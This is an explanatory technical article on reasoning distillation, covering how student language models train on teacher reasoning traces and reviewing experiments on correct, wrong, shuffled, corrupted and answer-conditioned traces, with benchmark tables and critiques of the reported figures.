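# What makes a teacher model's reasoning traces good training data for a student model

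## How does a student model learn from a teacher's reasoning traces?

In reasoning distillation, one language model, the student, trains on reasoning written by another, the teacher. Given a hard problem, a teacher usually writes at length before it settles on an answer. It may set up an equation, try an approach, drop it, and check a result. The text between the problem and the final answer is called the trace. People and ordinary computer programs can also write traces, and a student can train on those in the same way.

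Developers distil mainly because small models are cheap to run. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that major AI companies routinely make lighter versions of their own best models this way. Lu (2025) pointed out in *On-Policy Distillation* that small models can also run on a customer's own machines, and that with strong training they often beat larger general models within one field. Researchers have proposed several properties of traces that could affect how good the student becomes: whether a trace is correct, how long it is, whether it includes self-correction, how well it is organised, and how close it is to the student's own way of writing.

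The technique is older than reasoning models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) begins its history with 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities over all the possible answers. In 2016, Kim and Rush trained the student on text that the teacher had generated. This method doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even with a model that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Two later projects, Distilling Step-by-Step and Orca, added the teacher's explanations to the training text, according to *TraceForge* (2026).

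### From a pool of problems to a training set

A researcher first runs the teacher on a pool of problems. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, answer each of 200,000 mathematics problems once. They prompted it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They capped each response at 12,288 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then discarded responses that were unfinished or fell into repetition.

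That recipe has no test of correctness. Many others use rejection sampling, in which the researcher generates many traces and keeps only those whose final answer is correct. A teacher picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so repeated runs on one problem give different traces, some right and some wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-4B 16 times on each of 3,000 problems. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in the right answer, so rejection sampling would discard the other 25,778, more than half.

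The filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps a trace with two errors that cancel out and discards a sound argument with a mistake in its last line. It also skews the data towards easy problems. Unless the researcher limits the number of traces per problem, a problem that the teacher solves on all 16 tries supplies 16 traces, while a problem that it solves once supplies one.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the training loss

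The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to predict a fixed set of example texts token by token. Each example consists of a problem, a trace and an answer. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), for instance, the problem is the user's message, and the model's reply contains the trace between two markers, followed by the answer. The student is trained to predict only the tokens in the reply.

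The student learns by predicting each token of the teacher's trace, without generating any text of its own. At each position, it receives the problem and the teacher's tokens so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by freezing them and training small added matrices.

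A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to it. A token that the student expects has a surprisal near zero, and an unexpected token has a high one. The training loss is the average surprisal over the N tokens of the training text:

training loss = (1/N) × Σ −log p(token | problem, earlier tokens)

Suppose a student gives 95 tokens in a 100-token trace a probability of 0.9 each and the other five a probability of 0.05 each. With natural logarithms, each easy token has a surprisal of about 0.105 and each hard token about 3.0. The easy tokens add up to about 10 and the hard ones to about 15, so the mean loss is about 0.25 per token, and the five hard tokens account for about 60% of it.

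Raising the probability of the hard tokens also reduces the loss fastest. The slope of −log p is −1/p, which is −20 at a probability of 0.05 and about −1.1 at 0.9. A small rise in the probability of a hard token at 0.05 therefore lowers the loss about 18 times as much as the same rise for an easy token at 0.9.

Yu and colleagues tested whether this emphasis helps by replacing −log p with −p, which has the same slope everywhere. Training with −p produced better students on simple worked solutions averaging 426 tokens, but much worse ones on long traces averaging 9,062 tokens. Two of the students trained on long traces with −p wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with roughly 14,000 and 13,000 after standard training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the hard tokens in a simple solution are mostly noise, whereas many of those in a long trace mark points where the writer changes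 course, such as by abandoning an approach or stopping. The longer answers are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

During SFT the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. Song and Zheng note that, in the worst case, the harm from small imitation errors grows with the square of the length, so a trace twice as long could lead to four times the harm. On-policy distillation responds to this problem by having the student write the text and the teacher score its tokens.

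### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Researchers mostly judge students on problems whose answers a program can check. Four tests recur:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.
- MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, in five levels of difficulty, from a larger collection called MATH.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
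- LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems sorted by date, so that a tester can pick ones newer than a model's training data.

The best-known use of the method dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built the training set. An intermediate version of R1 produced several responses to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. When no fixed rule could check an answer, another DeepSeek model compared it with a reference answer. The company also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because they were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens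 each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Almost half of the samples were mathematics.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on this set for two to three passes. It used SFT alone, without the reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards) that had produced R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
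| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), no long reasoning | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |

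The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the version trained on the teacher's traces scored 72.6%. So a small model could gain more from a strong teacher's traces than from its own trial and error, at least at that scale. But all six students trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show which features of the traces helped.

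By 2026 companies were using distillation in several ways. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards merges the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission by collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

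Laboratories have responded by guarding the traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained students on coding and defensive-security tasks, and that those given the exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. Summaries are shorter as well as vaguer, so this result alone cannot show how much of the advantage came from the exact wording and how much from the additional text.

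### One problem, several traces

In this invented example, the problem is to make 19 from 3, 5 and 8, using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction and multiplication. All four traces reach the same correct answer, 3 × 8 − 5.

| Kind of trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | We need 19 from 3, 5 and 8. Try 3 × 5 = 15. Then 15 + 8 = 23, too big, and 15 − 8 = 7, too small. Hmm. Maybe 5 × 8 = 40, minus 3 is 37. No. Wait, what about 3 × 8 = 24? Then 24 − 5 = 19. Check: 3, 8 and 5, once each. Good. |
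| Compressed | 3 × 5 leads to 23 or 7, and 5 × 8 to 37. But 3 × 8 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19. |
| Human-written | Since 3 × 8 = 24, subtracting 5 gives 19. |
| Solver-generated | 3+5=8, left 8 8: 16, 0, 64, fail. 5−3=2, left 2 8: 10, 6, 16, fail. 3×5=15, left 8 15: 23, 7, 120, fail. 3+8=11, left 5 11: 16, 6, 55, fail. 8−3=5, left 5 5: 10, 0, 25, fail. 3×8=24, left 5 24: 29, 19, goal. |

A raw trace is the teacher's unedited reasoning, including false starts and checks. A compressed trace is a shorter version of the raw trace, rewritten by a model. A human-written trace usually presents the solution that worked and omits the search for it. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, names this as a weakness of human solutions as training targets, since they often leave out reflection and checking. A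 solver-generated trace is the log of an algorithm, here one that tries every combination in a fixed order. It contains more failures than the raw trace, with no comments on them.

Experimenters also damage traces to find out which parts matter. They make a pruned trace by deleting selected steps or tokens from a raw one, for example everything from "Try 3 × 5" to "No". A truncated trace is a raw trace cut off after a set number of tokens. If the cut here fell after "too big", the student would train on a correct answer that the remaining text does not lead to. A swapped trace is a well-formed trace from another problem, such as making 14 from 2, 4 and 6.

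### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If students trained on the raw traces score higher than students trained on the human solutions, a researcher has to rule out simpler causes before crediting the style of the traces. Both sets should cover the same problems, because a stronger teacher solves harder problems and rejection sampling then adds those only to its set. Both sets should also have the same share of correct answers, and the students should start from the same model and train on the same amount of text for the same number of steps. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes the traces from the training recipe, which is how often the student sees each example, how the loss is divided among the tokens, and how many updates the student receives. A test of traces should vary the traces while keeping the recipe fixed.

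These conditions can conflict. In Yu and colleagues' data, a long trace has about 21 times as many tokens as a simple solution. Matching the text in 10,000 long traces would take about 213,000 simple solutions, which requires either far more problems or many repetitions. If the number of problems is fixed, students trained on long traces see about 21 times as much text. No experimental design removes this conflict, but extra control groups help. *Compress-Distill* covers two teachers, four students, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its 48 main runs compare raw traces, two kinds of compressed trace, and answers with no trace. Further runs use truncated traces to separate the benefit of good compression from the benefit of shorter text.

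Test scores can also be misleading. Students trained on long traces write long answers, and most evaluations stop a model after a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't given its answer by then, it is marked wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a student that averages 14,000 would typically be cut off a little over halfway through, and its score would reflect the limit more than its reasoning. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens. Scores can be unreliable, too, when training and test problems overlap. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases.

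Scores on small tests are noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so when a student answers each one once, a single problem is worth 3.3 points. For a student that solves about half of them, chance alone gives a standard error of roughly nine points, so a five-point lead over another student is weak evidence that it is better. DeepSeek therefore sampled 64 answers to each problem and reported the average, and Yu and colleagues sampled 16. Averaging removes most of the luck of a single attempt, but a student whose training happened to suit a few of the 30 problems will still look better than it is.

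## Do the traces have to be correct?

Rejection sampling is based on the assumption that traces with right answers make better training data than traces with wrong ones. But "correct" can mean that a trace reaches the right final answer, that its individual steps are right, or that each step builds on what came before and a "wait" introduces a doubt about something earlier in the trace.

A trace can have a correct answer, correct steps or coherent reasoning without having all three, as these attempts to make 19 from 3, 5 and 8 show. "3 × 8 = 27, and 24 − 5 = 19" contains a wrong step but ends in the right answer. "3 × 8 = 27, and 27 − 5 = 22" is coherent, since the subtraction uses the result of the multiplication, but its answer is wrong. In "Wait, is that right? So what is 3 × 8? It's 24. Alternatively, 24 − 5 = 19", every calculation and the answer are correct, but there is no earlier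 step for "is that right?" to refer to. Rejection sampling would discard only the trace that ends in 22.

### Damaging one property at a time

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried to separate these properties. They collected 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, correctly answered competition mathematics problems. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each damaged set, using the same settings. They tested each copy on MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC23 (40 problems from an easier American contest) and OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems).

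In some sets, the researchers damaged the content of the steps. One set had an equal number of QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers. In others, the researchers replaced a share of the digits with random ones or removed reasoning keywords such as "wait" and "but".

The rest of the damage affected how the steps fit together. A second model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed course. The researchers shuffled some or all of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces. They did not change the written solution that follows each trace. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

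| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
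| 33% of steps deleted | 23.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| 33% of steps replaced | 33.3 | 63.7 |
| All steps replaced | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues describe students trained on wrong-answer traces as only 3.2 points worse than those trained on correct traces. That loss is larger than it sounds, because correct traces raised the average score by just 9.6 points. Wrong-answer traces raised it by 6.4 points, about two thirds as much. The paper gives the untrained student's average as 56.7, but its four scores actually average 54.2. Starting from 54.2, wrong-answer traces produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct traces, which is still a larger loss than "3.2 points" suggests.

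The gap between the two students is also uncertain. Most of it comes from AIME, where the student trained on correct traces solved 12 of the 30 problems and the one trained on traces with wrong answers solved 9. The two tied on AMC23 and were 0.6 points apart on MATH500. In the keyword experiment, removing 20%, 50% and 100% of the keywords produced average scores of 62.3, 65.9 and 63.0. Removing more keywords had no consistent effect, so differences of about three points may well be chance.

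A student can learn from traces in which 70% of the digits are random, but not from traces in which all of them are. Training on fully random digits lowered the student's MATH500 score from 84.8% to 5.4%. The 70% traces still work probably because the right digit remains the most likely one. With the 30% of digits left unchanged and another 7% right by chance, about 37% are right, while each of the nine wrong digits appears only about 7% of the time. The right digit is therefore about five times as likely as any other, so training still favors predicting it if the student can work it out from the context. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the context no longer helps.

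Shuffling all the steps in a trace removed all or nearly all of the gain, even though every calculation was still there. The student still sounded like a reasoning model, but it wrote about 18,000 tokens per answer on AIME, compared with about 13,000 for the student trained on intact traces. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Replacing the steps with steps from other problems, which is close to using a swapped trace, did even more harm. The student trained on those traces referred to attempts it had never made and wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

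With all the steps deleted, the student trained only on the final written solutions, which were short and all correct. It then did worse on AIME than before training, averaging 620 tokens per answer.

The results support a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Randomizing every digit, which damages content, produced the worst score. Shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of the steps lowered the score by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as using wrong answers. The student could still learn from traces with a fair number of random digits or misplaced steps, but not from traces in which all the digits were random or all the steps were out of place.

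### Local and compounding errors

A year earlier, Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, found a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. They trained Pythia-410m, a small open model, on traces from a program that did school arithmetic or found the median of a list. Because a program wrote the traces, they could control exactly which errors went in.

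They compared two kinds of error. They added local errors, which they call static noise, after the program had finished. One digit is wrong, but later steps use the right value, as in "3 × 8 = 27, and 24 − 5 = 19". They added compounding errors, or dynamic noise, while the program was running, so the mistake carries into every later step that uses the number, as in "3 × 8 = 27, and 27 − 5 = 22".

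The student tolerated local errors well. It learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when every training example had errors and 70% of the digits were corrupted, but it learned nothing at 90%. It tolerated fewer errors on harder tasks. Median finding was largely unaffected with 25% of digits corrupted, but suffered at higher levels. Compounding errors did much more damage. The student failed at every task when they affected more than half of the newly computed numbers, and its median finding began to suffer at about 30%.

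Havrilla and Iyer attribute the difference to redundancy. A model can draw on all the earlier steps when it predicts the next token. Most of those steps still support the right continuation after a local error, but a compounding error carries into every later step and leaves few uncorrupted ones. Consistent with this explanation, students trained on answers without traces lost accuracy in proportion to the share of corrupted examples.

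Missing lines could hurt too, and training on partial traces was worse than training with no traces at all. When the researchers deleted each line of every addition trace with 75% probability, accuracy fell to about 60%. When they deleted all the lines, accuracy was 91%.

This small model learned a fixed procedure almost from scratch. A student like Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already knows arithmetic, so it has another way to recognise a wrong digit. The mechanism probably generalises better than the exact thresholds.

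### Training only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues also tested traces with wrong answers, using more students and less noisy tests. They trained four students on each of two sets of Qwen3-4B's traces, 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. They ran every comparison with both the standard loss, −log p, and the alternative, −p. The table shows the average percentage solved on five mathematics tests after training with the standard loss, and the gain from incorrect traces as a share of the gain from correct ones.

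| Student | Untrained | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Across all the students and both losses, training on incorrect traces kept 94.7% of the gain. The Llama student fell furthest behind under the standard loss, but was only 0.6 points behind with −p. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, training on correct and incorrect traces gave scores that differed by about a point on average. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found that plain SFT on traces with wrong answers improved reasoning.

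Qwen3-4B wrote these traces with its long "thinking" mode switched off, so they average only 1,337 tokens. With that mode switched on, training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones by 0.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.1 points for the 4-billion one. Incorrect traces still kept more than 90% of the gain in both cases. With Google's Gemma3-12B-it, a teacher from another model family, the gaps were 0.6 and 0.1 points.

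In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added incorrect traces to a small supply of correct ones. With 512 correct traces, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 20.4%. Adding 2,560 incorrect traces raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The comparison doesn't control for the number of examples or updates, both of which were six times higher with the incorrect traces included. It shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding none, but not that it is as good as adding more correct ones.

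### The behavioral hypothesis

Yu and colleagues explain these results with what they call the behavioral hypothesis. They divide a trace's content into factual knowledge (such as theorems, problem details and calculation results) and reasoning behaviors (such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation). According to the hypothesis, a student gains mainly by learning the behaviors, which help it use knowledge it already has.

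One example is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. An incorrect trace rewrites the terms as (k + 1)/k but runs k from 2 to 502 instead of from 1 to 501, so it ends with 503/2. The trace is factually wrong from the choice of range onward, but it still includes the steps of finding the pattern, writing out the terms and canceling them.

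After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the problems in its own training set rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. Training on correct traces raised it to 36.4%. If students mainly learned facts from the traces, training on wrong answers should have lowered the score.

Students also seem to gain little from learning facts about many different problems. The researchers sampled about 64,000 traces each time, but varied the number of problems from 500 (128 attempts each) to 16,000 (four attempts each), and kept only the correct traces. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% at both extremes, and the other three students' scores changed by no more than 1.2 points.

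The researchers also trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, each only on problems it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B model. Both models improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, though they had almost no new answers to learn.

The scores over repeated attempts also support this. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 36.1% of MATH problems on an average attempt, but it solved 88.2% at least once in 16 attempts. After training on either correct or incorrect traces, those figures were 76.4% and 93.7%. So most of the improvement came from reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. A base model hasn't learned to answer questions in a fixed format, so some of the improvement, possibly many points, may have come just from learning to finish its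 solution and put the answer where the checker looks for it.

The effect of the loss also fits the hypothesis. The −p loss puts less weight on tokens that the student finds unlikely, so if the useful behaviors in a long trace lie in those tokens, −p should teach those behaviors badly. On long traces, switching to −p lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 45.6% to 40.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 46.4% to 17.0%. On simple worked solutions, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 22.8% to 37.4%. These differences are much larger than those between correct and incorrect traces, so for these students the choice of loss mattered more than whether the answers were correct.

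Most of this evidence comes from changing the facts in the traces while preserving the behavior. The hypothesis also predicts that a student will do worse if the behavior is removed and the facts are kept. Li and colleagues had in effect tested this by shuffling the steps, and the gain disappeared. They also found that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, worked about as well as full fine-tuning, and took this as a sign that the student was learning a pattern of reasoning rather than a large body of knowledge. Neither group isolated which behaviors matter.

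### How wrong were the wrong traces?

The correct and incorrect sets of traces differ in more than correctness, which weakens the comparison. The incorrect set is 16% larger, so its students received more training. It probably also contains harder problems, for the same reason that rejection sampling favours easy ones. Li and colleagues deliberately chose difficult problems because earlier work suggested that such problems produce better students. If that is right, the harder problems could have offset some of the harm done by wrong answers.

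The results with already-solved problems weaken this objection, since training on easy problems worked about as well as training on random ones. But those experiments used different students and only correct traces. A cleaner test would use only problems that the teacher sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and take one correct and one incorrect trace from each.

More importantly, a trace with a wrong answer may be almost entirely right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are "near-correct", with sound reasoning and a late slip in arithmetic or indexing, so we can infer little from their result about traces in which the reasoning breaks down. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly object that sorting traces by their answers puts a trivial formatting mistake in the same category as a deeply flawed argument. They, however,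 use convincing wrong solutions as examples for a model to avoid.

Some traces marked wrong may be right. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics traces whose answers didn't match the reference. It attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to marking errors, where either the reference answer was wrong or the checker had misread a right one, and only 27 to miscalculation. Gemini had to choose a single category for each trace and may have blamed the marking too often. The 71% also can't be applied to Yu and colleagues' data, because they used different problems and a different checker. Marking errors could still be a serious problem in other studies. Li and colleagues, for example, required mathematics answers to match the reference exactly, which can reject a right answer written in another form.

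Tian and colleagues also trained five students on equal numbers of "correct" and "wrong" traces. With the mathematics traces, students trained on correct ones scored only 0.6 points higher on average in mathematics. The researchers repeated the comparison with traces for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For these traces, Gemini attributed only 23% of the mismatches to the marking and found logical errors in almost half. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the four Qwen students scored 4 to 10 points higher when trained on correct traces, and the Llama student scored 0.9 points higher. Wrong answers seem to do more harm when the errors are real and the test depends on knowledge.

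In the same experiments, students trained on "wrong" mathematics traces beat students trained on correct ones by about 12 points on tests of general reasoning. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of mistakes, which they think keeps a student from overfitting to a few solution patterns. If most of the "wrong" traces were in fact right, that explanation is less convincing, and some other difference between the sets, such as the difficulty of the problems, may be responsible.

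The trace that started its product at the wrong term also contains a compounding error, since everything after the slip depends on it. Traces like this seem to teach well, which appears to conflict with the work on compounding errors. The difference may be how often errors occur. Havrilla and Iyer saw the most damage when they corrupted a large share of the numbers in every trace, so that many steps no longer followed from the ones before. In the product example, one step is wrong and the rest follow from it, so nearly every step would still teach the student to continue correctly from the previous one.

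### Right answers that teach badly

Traces that reach the right answer can still do harm. When a teacher can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for a trace that leads there. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on 935 mathematics problems. They had Qwen3-8B write one set of traces without seeing the answers and another after being shown each answer and asked to reach it. They kept only the traces with right answers and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

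The student trained on unaided traces scored 95.1% on MATH500, almost exactly its score before training, while the student trained on answer-led traces scored 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the first student scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%. The answer-led traces were shorter, but length didn't cause the gap, since a student trained on unaided traces cut to the same length still scored 95.0% on MATH500.

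Answer-led traces were more likely than unaided ones to state the answer early and then justify it. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of answer-led traces, compared with 26.6% of unaided ones. Lee and colleagues trained separate students on the answer-led traces that gave the answer early and on the rest. The former scored 64.2% on MATH500 and the latter 86.2%. Students trained on unaided traces for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difficulty of the problems explains little of the difference.

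Most of the harm came from the request to work towards the answer. When the teacher could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, the scores were 93.7% and 94.3%. The answer-led student also stated an answer early more often than the other student, even though it had no known answer to work back from, and it failed to finish 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. The penalty didn't appear on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model can pick an option without writing a derivation.

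### Which errors do harm

Student models are least affected by isolated errors, such as a wrong digit, a miscopied number, a wrong index, or a mistake near the end of a sound argument. These do little harm even when they make the final answer wrong. One likely reason is that such errors differ from trace to trace, while the right way to continue appears repeatedly.

Errors are harmful when they make the earlier text a poor guide to what comes next. Examples include steps in the wrong order, steps from other problems, and calculations with so many corrupted numbers that the right values are lost. Giving the answer before the reasons for it does similar harm, and is worse because the student sees the same pattern in trace after trace. Training on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions also lowers the student's scores, at least on tests of the same kind.

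A check on the final answer is a poor test of the reasoning, since it accepts even a justification written backwards from the answer. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which compares recipes for building reasoning datasets, found no benefit from keeping only the code traces that passed tests written by a language model. In the same paper, removing proof questions, which a numerical check handles badly, lowered the students' average score by 5.6 points. Discarding all incorrect traces does little harm when the teacher produces plenty of correct ones, but it can leave the student with too little to learn from when correct ones are scarce.

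## How do human-written solutions compare with model-written traces?

Datasets such as MATH and GSM8K include solutions that people wrote and checked. Nearly all of these solutions are correct at every step, which isn't true of model traces. Yet student models often learn more from model traces, sometimes even when every trace ends in a wrong answer.

### Human solutions, correct traces and wrong traces

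*Shape of Thought* used Gemma-2-27B-IT, an ordinary chat model from Google, as its main teacher. The researchers had it answer each training problem 64 times, then randomly picked one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, where available. They trained separate copies of each student on the human solutions, the correct traces and the wrong traces. For MATH, there were 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 correct traces and 6,076 wrong traces, so the human solutions had a slight advantage in number.

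Besides MATH500 and GSM8K, the researchers used two other tests. MBPP consists of about 1,000 short Python tasks, and its traces are just programs. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver makes a target number from three or four given numbers, and it has no human solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For untrained students, it shows the higher of their scores with and without four solved examples in the prompt.

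| Test | Student | Untrained | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-9B | – | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
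| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

These students learned very little mathematics from the human solutions. Training on them never raised a score on MATH500 or GSM8K by more than four points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it helped no more than putting four solved examples in the prompt.

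Model traces have the clearest advantage on GSM8K, where Gemma and Llama score 9 to 20 points higher when trained on them than on human solutions. However, the training sets were small. The teacher was so good at GSM8K that the researchers found wrong traces for only 594 problems, and they cut the other two sets to match. The MBPP sets had 354 examples each.

On MATH500, the advantage of wrong traces over human solutions is less certain. For Gemma-2-2B, it is two points, or ten problems. It held up when the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, which gave averages of 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong traces and 22.3% for correct ones. But the table shows each student's best score at any point in training, which favors runs with erratic scores. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 15% on MATH500 with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions, which reverses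 the order. On GSM8K, Llama's average was still higher with wrong traces, at 49% compared with 25%.

Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly better on MATH500 after training on human solutions than after training on Gemma's traces. The model could already solve more than half the problems, and the researchers suggest that Gemma may not have been a strong enough teacher for it. All four students are small models from 2024, and the teacher wrote short solutions rather than the long traces of a reasoning model.

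### Rewording the human solutions

*Shape of Thought* says model traces work better partly because they are closer to what the student itself would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, compared with 0.57 on the correct model traces and 0.58 on the wrong ones.

To test this explanation, the researchers had the teacher reword the human solutions without changing the logical steps or final answers. Training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's best MATH500 score from 17% to 20%. It raised Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, three points higher than the score from training on the teacher's own correct traces. Training on reworded programs also raised MBPP scores by 5 to 18 points.

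The wording clearly mattered, but the measured change in familiarity was tiny. The researchers measured familiarity with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 4 means that the student is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Rewording lowered the perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, so average surprisal fell by only 0.03. That is about a tenth of the 0.29 gap between the starting losses on human solutions and correct traces, yet rewording closed half of the gap in Gemma-2-2B's scores. The comparison is rough because the researchers must have calculated loss and perplexity differently. A loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.4, well below the reported values.

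An earlier experiment suggests how large a change in perplexity might be needed. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, an older open model, on 1,000 algebra problems from MATH, using two wordings of GPT-4's answers. The student scored 30.3% with the wording that had a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% with the one that had a perplexity of 4.66. Average surprisal differed by about 0.80 between the two wordings, 25 times the change in *Shape of Thought*, and the scores differed by about seven points. At that rate, rewording the human solutions should have added about 0.3 points, not 3 or 7.

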